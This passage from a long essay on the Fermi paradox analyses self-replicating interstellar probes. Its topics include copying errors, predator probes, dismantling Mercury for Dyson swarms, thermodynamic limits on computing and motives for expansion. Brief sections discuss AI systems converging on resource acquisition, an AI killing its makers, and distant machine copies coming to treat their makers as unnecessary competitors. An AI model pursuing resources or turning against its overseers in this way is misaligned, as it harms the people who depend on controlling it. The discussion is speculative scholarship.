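where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. For a cross-section of one square centimetre and a journey of 13 billion light-years, R is about 31, and Armstrong and Sandberg round it up to 40. At 80 percent of light speed or less, two probes per target are enough.

Dust is much denser inside a galaxy, so a probe at 99 percent of light speed might not even get out safely. A trip of 10 light-years at 10 percent of light speed seems manageable, because the distance is about a billion times shorter and a grain has to be some 1,200 times heavier to do the same damage. But a 500-tonne replicator would be a far bigger target than a square centimetre and would certainly need a shield.

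Some probes will fail whatever the design. If each one launches k copies and a share s of them arrive and reproduce, the lineage tends to grow as long as ks is greater than 1. With four copies and half of them lost, it still doubles every generation. Peacock (2018) argues in *Fermi and Lotka* that repeated dangers would thin out probes as they do species, so very few lineages would get far. But probes can make up their losses at every stop, which a species confined to one planet can't do after a disaster. To end the lineage, a danger would have to affect nearly all the probes, as a fault in their shared design might.

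### Errors that build up

Such a fault could develop gradually. Axel Kowald, who studies ageing, bases an argument on ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins. Ribosomes contain proteins, so an inaccurate ribosome helps to build even less accurate successors. If accuracy falls below a critical level, the errors grow until the cell can't make working proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay above that level, where the errors settle at a steady rate.

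Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, suggests that probes would fall below the threshold. In his toy model, the quality of a probe after n generations is

S(n) = qⁿ

With q = 0.95, each copy loses 5 percent of its parent's function. Copying slows as quality drops and stops when S reaches 0.1, after 45 generations, or 225 light-years at 5 light-years per hop. The first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000.

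The result depends heavily on q, for which Kowald has no measurement. For S to stay above 0.1 for 10,000 generations, each copy could lose at most 0.023 percent, about 200 times less than he assumes. More importantly, the formula doesn't allow later generations to restore what an earlier one lost.

Suppose a machine passes on a fraction *a* of its own inaccuracy and each round of manufacture adds an error *b*. If *a* is less than 1, the inaccuracy settles at *b*/(1 − *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1 percent, it levels off at 2 percent and is no worse after 10,000 generations than after 20. A machine can keep *a* below 1 by measuring each part against the original specification and rejecting the bad ones. The wavelength of a given laser line is the same at every star, so the measuring tools need not drift. Machinists can even make a surface flatter than any they started with by grinding three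 plates against one another in turn.

All this requires the specification to survive, and error-correcting codes help with that. Kowald points out that his catastrophe could happen without a single bit changing in the probe's computer, so codes alone can't prevent it, but they do protect the specification that inspection depends on.

Take a blueprint of 10¹⁵ bits, slightly more than Armstrong and Sandberg allow for the connections in a human brain. Let each bit have a one in a billion chance of changing per generation. If the probe keeps three copies and goes by the majority, a bit comes out wrong only when at least two copies fail at the same place, with a probability of about 3p², where p is the chance for one copy. With five copies it is about 10p³. The expected numbers of wrong bits are:

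| Copies of the blueprint | One line of descent, 10,000 generations | 100 billion acts of copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 billion | 10¹⁷ |
| 3 | 30 | 300 million |
| 5 | 0.0000001 | 1 |

With five copies, we should expect about one wrong bit in the whole galaxy. At the storage density of DNA, all five would weigh a few millionths of a gram. A probe could also compare a short digital fingerprint of the finished blueprint with that of the original and start again if they differed. Frank Tipler similarly proposed restrictions so basic that no mutant probe could function.

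The calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent. But a burst of radiation or a flaw in the voting circuit could damage all five at once, so a careful builder would store them apart and check them during the flight. Wiley compares the copying of machines to cell division. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion acts of copying, while a human body goes through some 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. The comparison is encouraging but not decisive, because many other people do get cancer.

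Ellery thinks mutation hardly matters, because 24 generations are enough to produce 424 billion probes. But to cross 100,000 light-years in 24 generations, the probes would have to average more than 4,000 light-years per hop. Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending probes straight to distant stars, which would reach almost every star in a galaxy within two or three generations. Builders worried about copying errors could choose longer flights, but these would expose the probes to more dust and radiation.

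Kowald concedes that a probe could in principle copy itself for ever, but claims that nobody would want to build one. High accuracy makes copying slower and more expensive, and engineers who live a few thousand years at most would have little interest in results from stars thousands of light-years away. His argument therefore depends on motive rather than engineering, and it has to hold for every civilisation, including any whose members are machines with no fixed lifespan.

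A harder problem is that even a perfect copy may not suit the next star. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), the main challenge for a self-copying probe's AI is adapting the design to whatever resources it finds. Ellery would prevent uncontrolled change by making the probe's programs read-only, but a probe that can't change its design may get stuck where the ores are unusual. One that can redesign itself may introduce changes that no error-checking code would flag. A fixed core with adjustable tools around it looks like a reasonable compromise, though nobody has shown that it would hold for 10,000 generations.

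### Probes that feed on probes

If mutations do get through, some probes might start to use others as raw material, because a probe is a convenient supply of refined metal and finished parts. The astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators could keep the number of probes down and so explain why we see none.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this on a simulated network of 500 stars. At each star, the number of prey R and predators P follow the equations that ecologists use for rabbits and foxes:

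dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = eRP − mP

Prey multiply at rate b until they approach the local limit K, and predators remove them at a rate set by d. Predators multiply by consuming prey, at a rate set by e, and die off at rate m. Further terms describe the movement of both between neighbouring stars.

The populations rise and fall over about 9 million years and then, if conditions are the same everywhere, settle down. If travel is ignored, the prey level off at R = m/e, which is 1,000 per star with the values in Forgan's main run. Predators therefore keep the prey 95 percent below their limit of 20,000, but every star still has plenty. When conditions vary from star to star, the totals keep fluctuating, but large numbers of prey persist. Forgan concludes that predation is "weak at best" as a solution to the Fermi paradox. The rates are guesses, so the figure of 1,000 means little, but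 in general prey survive because predators that eat nearly all of them run out of food.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that a mutant probe wouldn't depend on prey, because it could still mine asteroids as its ancestors did. When they add this to the equations, the original probes die out and the predators multiply about as fast as the originals would have. This model seems more realistic, and it is even worse for the idea that predators explain the silence. Predators would keep the total number of probes down only if they had lost the ability to use anything except other probes.

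Wiley adds that predators would have trouble catching the expansion front, because they travel no faster than their prey and have to stop just as often to build copies. Predators that arose behind the front might later overrun the settled region, but only after the front had passed.

Mutation is therefore more likely to change what the probes do than to stop them. A mutant can spread as long as it can still travel and copy itself. Instructions to collect a star's light or rebuild its planets do not help it reach the next star and may slow it down, so a lineage could lose them and still fill the galaxy.

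## What turning a galaxy into computing matter would require

A probe that can copy itself can also build solar collectors and computers. Harvesting a star's energy would take an enormous number of collectors, and the most obvious source of material for them is a planet.

### Taking a planet apart

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest starting with Mercury, which is about 70 percent metal and orbits close to the Sun. Scattering a planet into space takes at least its gravitational binding energy, roughly 3GM²/5R for a planet of mass M and radius R, where G is the gravitational constant. For Mercury this is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, as much as the Sun gives off in 80 minutes. Dyson estimated that Jupiter would take 800 years of the Sun's output.

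The builders would have to get that energy to Mercury before they had any collectors in space. Armstrong and Sandberg propose a feedback loop that starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. The panels power machines that mine material and launch it into space, where factories turn it into collectors that beam power back for more mining. They assume that a third of the sunlight reaches Mercury as useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into launching, that half the planet's material is suitable, and that turning rock into a working collector takes five years. On these assumptions, dismantling the planet takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the radius of its orbit, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, about the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

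These assumptions imply a doubling time. A square kilometre of collector near Mercury intercepts about 9.2 gigawatts, and a thirtieth of that goes into launching. At nine megajoules per kilogram, this lifts 34 kilograms a second, enough for about 140 square kilometres of new collector a year. If g is the yearly output per unit of existing area and D is the delay, the growth rate λ satisfies

λ = g e^(−λD)

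With g = 140 and D = 5 years, λ is about 1 per year, so the swarm doubles roughly every eight months. It needs 55 doublings to grow from one square kilometre to a full sphere. Even with slower factories and a delay of 50 years, the swarm would double every five years and be complete in less than three centuries.

Heat is a more serious problem. Near the end, the scheme delivers roughly 10²⁴ watts to Mercury. Most of this power ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it from its surface. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay on the scheme, calculates that Mercury would need a temperature of 97,000 kelvin to radiate the Sun's whole output. Even 10²⁴ watts would heat the surface to more than 20,000 kelvin, over three times as hot as the surface of the Sun. Rock and iron boil at around 3,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant solid mentioned in the essay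 melts at about 4,000.

The table shows how long the work would take if the builders had to keep the surface at a given temperature. The essay assumes that half the energy goes into lifting material, while Armstrong and Sandberg assume a tenth.

| Surface temperature | Power radiated | Time if half the energy lifts | Time if a tenth lifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 K | 4 × 10¹⁸ W | 14,000 years | 120,000 years |
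| 2,000 K | 7 × 10¹⁹ W | 850 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 3 × 10²⁰ W | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 1 × 10²¹ W | 53 years | 480 years |

Critics have also objected to how the power would reach Mercury. Mirrors and lenses can't make sunlight more intense than it is at the Sun's surface, because heat would then flow from a cooler body to a hotter one. Mirrors could therefore deliver at most about 5 × 10²¹ watts to Mercury, some 200 times too little. Sandberg replied that the collectors would instead convert sunlight into electricity and could send the energy on as microwaves, to which this limit doesn't apply. That answers the objection about mirrors, because the collectors get rid of the necessary waste heat in space. It doesn't solve the problem of heat on Mercury, which Sandberg accepts could slow mining concentrated in one place.

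He now prefers collectors made of thin foil, which would need only the largest asteroids. Sunlight pushes the foil outward, and this push weakens with the square of the distance, as the Sun's gravity does. A sheet weighing roughly a gram per square metre can therefore hover at any distance without orbiting. A complete sphere of such sheets at Mercury's distance would weigh about 4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, or 5 percent of the largest asteroid, Ceres. Small bodies are also easier to keep cool while machines take them apart. At a given density, binding energy grows as the fifth power of the radius and surface area as the square, so the time needed to shed the heat grows as the cube, and a body a tenth as wide as Mercury would take a thousandth of the time.

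Maintaining the swarm may be harder than building it. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, doubts that a large swarm could last, because its collectors need constant guidance to prevent one collision from setting off many others. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this manageable, since suitable orbits exist and the collectors would have plenty of power for steering. A civilisation and its descendants would have to keep steering the collectors for as long as they wanted the star's light.

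Dismantling Mercury would probably take much longer than the estimated 31 years, but this makes little difference to the argument about galaxies. Even 120,000 years is short compared with the millions of years an expansion front would take to cross the Milky Way, and new probes could leave long before the dismantling was finished.

### How much computing a star could power

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each erased bit. The Sun's output could therefore pay for

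(3.8 × 10²⁶ W) / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second.

Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, puts the Milky Way's luminosity at 65 billion times the Sun's. All of that light could power about 9 × 10⁵⁷ bit erasures per second.

Today's computers use far more energy than the Landauer limit. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for low-energy circuits, puts the energy of one switching operation in an ordinary chip at about a million times the limit. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) puts the figure for conventional computers at around a hundred million times. At those efficiencies, the Sun could power only 10³⁹ to 10⁴¹ operations a second.

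Erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder computer. But a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a colder computer needs far more surface to radiate the same power. *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence Through Dyson Sphere-like structures* (2024) gives the radius of a sphere around a Sun-like star at three temperatures, in astronomical units (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The other columns follow from the two laws.

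| Temperature | Radius | Radiating area compared with 300 K | Erasures per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 K | 0.017 AU | 1/10,000 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 1 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 30 K | 170 AU | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ |

Cooling from 300 to 30 kelvin allows ten times as many erasures but requires 10,000 times the area, so each square metre performs a thousandth as many. The 30-kelvin sphere would be more than five times as wide as Neptune's orbit. It would weigh slightly more than the Earth if made of foil at a gram per square metre, or as much as 17 Jupiters at the density of Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors.

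### Where to put the computers

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, asks how best to arrange a given amount of material around a star. For a complete sphere at temperature T, around a star of luminosity L and surface temperature T∗, the greatest possible number of erasures per second is

r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T∗)

The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work when it takes in the heat at T∗ and releases waste heat at T. The factor of 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away more entropy than the simple estimate includes. For the Sun and a sphere at 300 kelvin, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷, a quarter more than the simple estimate.

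A sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun is already about 95 percent efficient, so enlarging it can't add much usable energy. A larger sphere is colder, which means each erasure takes less energy, but the temperature falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the radius. The mass of a sphere of fixed thickness grows as the square of the radius. Computing therefore grows only as the fourth root of mass, and doubling the mass adds just 19 percent.

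A civilisation with too little material to catch all of a star's light should build as close to the star as possible. In theory, a single satellite would do the most at less than two stellar radii from the star's centre, but no known material would stay solid there, so the satellite's melting point would limit how close it could orbit. Wright concludes that small, hot spheres usually make the best use of mass. He also finds that a swarm on random orbits should have enough material to cover a complete sphere several times over, because its members often shade one another. Enough material to cover the sphere once would catch only 63 percent of the light, while three times as much would catch 95 percent.

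*Slysh haloes* (2026) objects that Wright's small spheres get the most computing per kilogram, whereas cold spheres get the most per joule. A long-lived civilisation with plenty of material but limited energy should therefore prefer cold spheres. The disagreement is about which resource is scarce, and this could change over time. A new settlement has few collectors and more sunlight than it can use, so it would do best to build close to its star. Once it had captured most of the light, it could get more computing only by spreading out and cooling down, unless it saved energy for a colder future.

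Wright's analysis also counts against Bradbury's Matrioshka brain, in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. If the inner shell is at T₁ and the outer one at T₂, then, apart from the constant factor (4/3)L/(k ln 2), the inner shell contributes 1/T₁ − 1/T∗ to the total computation and the outer shell contributes 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The T₁ terms cancel, leaving 1/T₂ − 1/T∗, which the outer shell could have achieved alone. The inner shell has to be built but adds no computation, and it lowers the total if the engines are less than perfect.

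This result holds only for computers at the Landauer limit. If each operation uses a fixed amount of energy whatever the temperature, the amount of computing depends on the total work the shells can extract, and each shell can reuse the energy that the shell inside it gives off as heat. Wright calculates that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin, could do work equal to 3.6 times the star's energy output. Nested shells would therefore help a civilisation whose computers were as inefficient as ours, but the advantage would disappear as its computers approached the limit.

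### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasure. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and returns one. When it returns 0, three inputs could have produced that result, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate returns enough to reconstruct its inputs. According to *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026), Rolf Landauer argued that most real computing would need many irreversible steps, but Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to make any computation reversible. Bennett's machine keeps a record of its steps, copies out the answer, and runs backwards to undo the record without erasing it.

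In principle, such a machine needs no energy once it has started. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described one made of billiard balls that collide on a frictionless table. But Bennett, quoted by Earley, calculated that varying tides from the turbulent atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble the balls within a few hundred collisions. A real machine has to correct its errors and eventually erase the information it collects about them, which uses the usual amount of energy for erasure. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, counts resetting the memory as another unavoidable energy loss.

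Speed also has a price, because the heat produced by each reversible step is roughly proportional to how fast the machine takes it. Suppose a computer has N devices that each take f steps per second. It gives off heat in proportion to Nf². If the available power P is fixed, the best speed is proportional to √(P/N), and the total number of steps per second is

N × √(P/N) = √(NP)

Four times as many devices can therefore do twice as much computing on the same power, with each running at half the speed.

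Earley applies the same reasoning to a ball of computers that can lose heat only through its surface. The total speed of irreversible computers grows in proportion to the surface area A, and most of the interior is useless for computing. The total speed of reversible computers grows as √(AV), where V is the volume. Making the ball ten times as wide makes the irreversible machine 100 times as fast and the reversible one about 316 times as fast. For much larger computers, gravity and the risk of collapse into a black hole impose tighter limits.

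Reversible computing would give a lineage that had already caught all of a star's light more reason to keep converting matter. Doubling the mass of irreversible computers at the Landauer limit increases their speed by 19 percent, but doubling the mass of reversible ones could increase it by up to 41 percent, as long as errors stay rare. The total of 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second also doesn't limit the number of logical steps, since a reversible machine could take many steps for each bit it erased.

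### How much material the collectors need

The mass of a Dyson sphere depends mostly on what it is for. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) notes that thin chips, solar panels or carbon nanotubes would need far less material than Dyson's original. Lacki assumes habitats as heavy as the walls of a building. These are the totals for one complete sphere around the Sun:

| Design | Mass per square metre | Total mass |
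| --- | --- | --- |
| Dyson's habitats, at 2 AU | About 2,000 kg | One Jupiter |
| Lacki's habitats | 1,000 kg | 60 Earths |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors | 3.92 kg | Half of Mercury |
| Hovering foil, at Mercury's distance | About 1 g | 5 percent of Ceres |

The lightest design needs less than one ten-millionth of the mass that the heaviest needs. Finding enough material for habitats would be a problem even around the Sun, because Mercury, Venus, the Earth and Mars have only about twice the Earth's mass in total, and the giant planets are mostly hydrogen and helium. One small planet has enough material for collectors.

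A galaxy is harder to cover than a hundred billion copies of the Sun, because its light comes mainly from a minority of very bright stars. By Lacki's rough estimate, stars brighter than the Sun produce 97 percent of the light near us, and those at least ten times brighter produce 85 percent. A sphere of habitats around a bright red giant could weigh as much as the star itself. Thin collectors would reduce the mass here too, but the star's light limits how thin they can be. Light from a star with the Sun's mass but a thousand times its brightness would blow away a sheet of one gram per square metre. The sheet would have to weigh about a kilogram per square metre to stay in place. A sphere of such sheets, far enough out to be only as warm as one at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would weigh about seven times as much as Earth. Some planetary systems might supply that much material, but others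 would fall short. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) points out that a swarm too large for its system's own heavy elements would need imports from other stars.

The galaxy as a whole has more than enough material for the collectors. At the density of Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors, capturing the light of 65 billion Suns would take about 10³⁴ kilograms, or 5,400 solar masses. Lacki gives the Milky Way's gas a mass of about 7 billion solar masses and its stars about ten times as much. Elements heavier than helium make up a little over 1 percent of the combined mass, or roughly a billion solar masses. The collectors would use about five millionths of these heavier elements.

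A galaxy contains enough material for even a very cold structure around the whole of it. Lacki imagines a cloud of tiny antennas that absorbs all the galaxy's light and gives it off again at a few kelvin. Metal wire antennas would weigh several million Suns, and finding enough of the right metals in the gas could be difficult. Carbon nanotube antennas could weigh as little as 70,000 Suns. That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that the nanotubes work perfectly and that the rest of each device weighs almost nothing. But even a hundred times that mass would be less than 1 percent of the galaxy's heavy elements.

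Energy therefore limits computing long before the supply of heavy elements does. If a civilisation turned every heavy atom in the galaxy into computers and divided the starlight equally among them, each kilogram would get about a hundredth of a watt. A human brain uses more than a thousand times as much per kilogram. Most of the converted matter could serve only as memory or as very slow reversible hardware.

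### Mining the stars

Nearly all of those heavy elements are inside stars. By the figures Lacki uses for the Sun's composition, the Sun's iron weighs 400 times as much as the Earth but makes up only 0.12 percent of the Sun's mass.

In 1985 David Criswell suggested that a civilisation could remove material from a star, a process he called star lifting. Collectors would direct part of the star's light back onto a small patch of its surface, heating the gas until it escaped. Scoggins and Kipping (2022) studied this in *Lazarus Stars* as a way to keep a star from brightening as it ages. For the Sun, this would mean removing about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, or 2 percent of the mass of Ceres. The minimum energy to lift a mass m from the surface of a star of mass M and radius R is GMm/R, which for the Sun is 190 billion joules per kilogram. If the process were perfectly efficient, it would use 0.03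 percent of the Sun's output. Scoggins and Kipping cite an earlier estimate, about a hundred times higher, for a method that drives the gas off as a stronger stellar wind.

At the minimum energy per kilogram, taking the whole Sun apart would use all its present output for about 30 million years, and at the higher estimate for about 3 billion. It would actually take longer, because the Sun would dim as it lost mass. Collecting only some of the heavy elements is more practical. To get one Earth mass of iron, a civilisation would have to lift and sort about 5 × 10²⁷ kilograms of gas, roughly two and a half times the mass of Jupiter. The lifting would take at least 80,000 years of the Sun's full output. That is short compared with a galaxy's lifetime, but the same energy could take Mercury apart about half a billion times.

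After all this mining, about 98 percent of the material would still be hydrogen and helium. Helium forms almost no chemical compounds, and hydrogen is useful for building mainly when combined with heavier elements such as carbon. To make solid computers from most of the gas, a civilisation would have to fuse it into heavier elements. Lacki notes that even the habitats around bright stars would need fusion reactors as big as small stars.

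Fusing hydrogen into heavier elements turns roughly 0.8 percent of its mass into energy. Fusing all the hydrogen in the Milky Way's stars and gas would release nearly 10⁵⁶ joules, as much as the galaxy gives off in 100 billion years at its present brightness. To finish in a billion years, a civilisation would have to get rid of energy at a hundred times the rate the galaxy now emits it.

Moravec's estimate of 10⁴¹ simulated cities in a galaxy assumes that nearly every atom in its stars is converted into computing matter. No law of physics seems to forbid this, but it would either take longer than the galaxy has existed or make the galaxy enormously brighter. A lineage could capture nearly all the starlight and run computers on it while rebuilding much less than a millionth of the galaxy's ordinary matter. For any lineage that could have finished by now, "converting a whole galaxy" would therefore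 mean capturing its light and rebuilding some of its planets and asteroids, leaving most of the ordinary matter as gas and stars.

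## Whether any civilisation would want to, and why one may be enough

A civilisation that could fill a galaxy might not want to. Some writers who expect expansion respond with reasons to expand that would apply to almost any civilisation, while others argue that one willing civilisation would be enough to fill a galaxy.

### Reasons to spread

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including acquiring more resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this *instrumental convergence*. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to breed orchids can both use more matter and energy, even if neither values expansion for its own sake.

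The argument works best for resources close to home. Collectors around a star 1,000 light-years away can't easily send their power back, and a reply from a computer there would arrive 2,000 years after the question was sent. Distant stars are useful mainly to agents whose goals can be served there. An agent that wants as many theorems proved as possible may not mind where they are proved, but one that wants more comfort at home gains almost nothing from distant stars.

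Even so, a small group might be able to carry out the whole project. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching 30-gram replicators towards every galaxy we could reach would take at most six hours of the Sun's energy output. They say the people who might want to try include space enthusiasts, certain religious groups and utilitarians who wish to fill the universe with value. Ivliev adds the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who thought spreading life through the cosmos was a duty.

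Even a civilisation with modest aims might expand as insurance, because a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could destroy a civilisation confined to a few stars. Ivliev compares the resources needed for backups with the expected loss they prevent, and the resources needed are tiny. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 0.01c carries 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collector near the Earth's orbit could supply in less than a day.

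But insurance doesn't require a whole galaxy. Suppose each settlement has an even chance of surviving some long period, independently of the others. The chance of losing them all is about one in a thousand with ten settlements and about one in 10³⁰ with a hundred, so adding more gives almost no extra protection. The main remaining danger is something that strikes them all together, such as a war or a fault in shared software, and extra settlements protect much less against that.

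Fear of rivals gives a civilisation a reason to expand further. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine civilisations that would all be content to leave the universe alone, except that each worries another will seize it first. Since claiming it takes so few resources, each has a reason to move early. A government might also send "police probes" everywhere to stop its own dissidents from escaping and founding a rival power. These probes could stay inconspicuous at each star and use little of its energy.

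### Selection at the frontier

Even if most settlers have no strong wish to expand, those who do may end up holding the frontier. Two groups might both travel at 0.1c in hops of 10 light-years, with one stopping for 500 years at each star and the other for 1,000. When the faster group has crossed the galaxy, the slower one is a little over halfway, and the faster group's descendants hold nearly all the new territory.

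The economist Robin Hanson developed this idea in 1998 in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Settlers who save resources for later fall behind those who use everything for the next launch, so the frontier fills with lineages that use up what they find and move on. Armstrong and Sandberg object that this selection takes many generations of short hops. They propose sending probes straight to distant stars, in which case there may be only two steps between the home world and its last colony, leaving little opportunity for selection. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger for a lineage that crosses the galaxy in 10,000 hops.

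Selection at the frontier favours settlers who spread quickly, whether or not they build Dyson spheres. They would build large collectors only if these helped them launch sooner or faster. Large collectors could help, because a probe at 0.99c carries about 1,200 times as much kinetic energy as the same probe at 0.1c. But once a probe is close to the speed of light, more energy hardly makes it faster.

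The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that AI might escape evolutionary pressures and have no tendency to expand. *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would be unlikely to lose all interest in expanding afterwards. That reply doesn't apply to an AI that never harmed anyone. A better reply is that selection acts on anything that copies itself with variations, whether evolved or designed. An AI that makes no copies, or copies itself perfectly, would escape that selection.

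### Why one exception may be enough

If choice is to explain the silence, every civilisation, and every faction able to launch a probe, must make the same choice for as long as it lasts. Brin's principle of non-exclusiveness, that alien species will not all behave alike, makes this requirement hard to meet. Wright and colleagues, in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), use the term *monocultural fallacy* for explanations that fail to meet it because they assume that a whole civilisation, or all of them, has a single culture with a single set of wishes.

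Even if each civilisation has a 99 percent chance of never launching, at least one of 1,000 independent civilisations will almost certainly launch. A 99 percent chance is also hard for a long-lived civilisation to maintain. One that survives for 100 million years and reconsiders every 1,000 years makes the choice 100,000 times. To have a 99 percent chance of never launching, it can have no more than about a one in ten million chance of deciding to launch each time.

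Wiley uses similar reasoning to estimate how many probes should be in the solar system now. He multiplies the number of societies that have ever existed, counting colonies separately, by the share that send probes, the number of missions each sends and the fraction of the galaxy that each mission reaches. The result is between 100 and 100 billion probes. He calls this absurd and takes it as a sign of how serious the paradox is. But even his low estimate assumes 100,000 societies, a tenth of which send probes. If fewer than one society in a thousand sends probes, and his other low values stay the same, the expected number drops below one.

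All these calculations become much weaker if the choices are correlated. Suppose there is a probability c that some shared reason makes every civilisation abstain, and that otherwise each has an independent chance p of expanding. The probability that all N abstain is

c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ᴺ

If c is 10 percent, the chance that every civilisation abstains never falls below 10 percent, however many there are. Our uncertainty about p has the same effect. If p is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.001 percent, the chance that all 1,000 abstain is about 50 percent, because they would almost certainly all abstain at the lower value.

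Civilisations could all choose restraint without being in contact, as long as the same facts led them to that decision. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that such convergence could be strong enough, since it would have to include every member of every species, whatever they valued. But they accept that one civilisation might keep its colonies alike if few generations separated them. An early civilisation could also impose restraint on all later ones, in which case a single decision would be enough. Explaining the absence of visible megastructures by choice therefore requires either a reason that would persuade nearly everyone or a civilisation able to enforce restraint.

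### Copies that might get out of hand

In a 1983 reply to Tipler, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating machines, because it would see the danger to itself. They calculated that such machines, if they copied themselves without restraint, would consume the mass of the galaxy in about two million years.

Starting from a replicator as heavy as Freitas's, the machines would need about 118 doublings to match the mass of the Milky Way's stars and gas. Sagan and Newman's schedule of two million years allows about 17,000 years per doubling, which seems generous. But most of this mass is inside stars, and taking the Sun apart would use its entire energy output for at least 30 million years. Runaway machines therefore couldn't consume the galaxy on that schedule, but they could still consume planets and asteroids within a few million years,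 which would be disastrous for anyone living on them.

Wiley thinks Sagan and Newman were wrong to picture something like a present-day space probe with self-copying recklessly added. He expects an advanced civilisation's probes to be at least as intelligent as humans and able to recognise defective offspring. If we wouldn't expect a group of wise humans exploring the galaxy to turn into a cancer, he argues, we shouldn't expect it of such probes. This assumes that intelligent probes would also keep their makers' values, which intelligence doesn't guarantee.

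Ivliev's reply is more convincing. Fear of uncontrolled copying is a reason to limit the number of copies and have them inspect one another, or to send probes that can't copy themselves, rather than to send nothing.

The bigger difficulty is that Sagan and Newman's argument applies only to prudent civilisations. Wiley sets aside malicious builders because neither side in the debate had them in mind, but a malicious or careless civilisation could fill a galaxy. If runaway machines are as dangerous as Sagan and Newman believed, prudent civilisations also have a strong reason to watch for machines built by others, and the obvious way to do that is to station their own probes around the galaxy.

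Distant copies might also become enemies. In 1982, letters to *Physics Today*, summarised by Science Frontiers, warned that radiation could alter the machines' programs and that the machines might come to treat their makers as unnecessary competitors. This could happen even without a malfunction. A colony 1,000 light-years away would wait at least 2,000 years for an answer from home, so it would have to make its own decisions and might develop its own interests. A ruler who cares most about staying in charge could reasonably prefer to have no colonies. This is one of the better reasons for restraint, though it would not deter people who want to leave because they dislike the ruler.

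### Growth that can't last

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox relies on a bad analogy with human expansion. Human populations that grew exponentially have often, perhaps always, run into limits. Other groups, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have not grown so fast and are no less intelligent. If rapid growth is unsustainable everywhere, civilisations that try it either slow down or collapse. The silence would then show only that no civilisation is expanding exponentially, while slow-growing and collapsed ones could be common.

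Exponential growth can't continue for ever, but filling a galaxy doesn't require fast growth. To go from one star to 100 billion in 100 million years, a lineage needs an average growth rate of 0.000025 percent a year. Jones gives a rate 60 times higher for human hunter-gatherers. Slow growth could explain why a lineage that started ten billion years ago hasn't finished only if the rate were below 0.00000025 percent a year, which is practically no growth at all.

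Collapse is the more promising half of the argument, but it explains the absence only if it affects almost every settlement. Wiley doubts that a collapse could spread through a settled galaxy, because so little can travel between stars. A colony running out of resources also has a reason to move, and Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves note that shortages often drive migration.

A sustainable civilisation could be highly visible. Haqq-Misra and Baum define a civilisation as sustainable if its use of resources grows no faster than their supply. A civilisation that built a Dyson sphere to capture all its star's light and then stopped growing would meet this condition for as long as the star shone steadily. It would not need to settle elsewhere. Haqq-Misra and Baum also accept that slow-growing civilisations might explore with small, long-lived probes, and they recommend searching the solar system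 for such probes.

*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) takes up the complaint that the usual argument generalises from a single planet. That is a fair criticism of Hart, who explicitly compared settling the galaxy with settling the Earth. But the evidence for collapse also comes from Earth, and much of it from small societies, such as Easter Island's, that had nowhere else to go.

### Impatience and contentment

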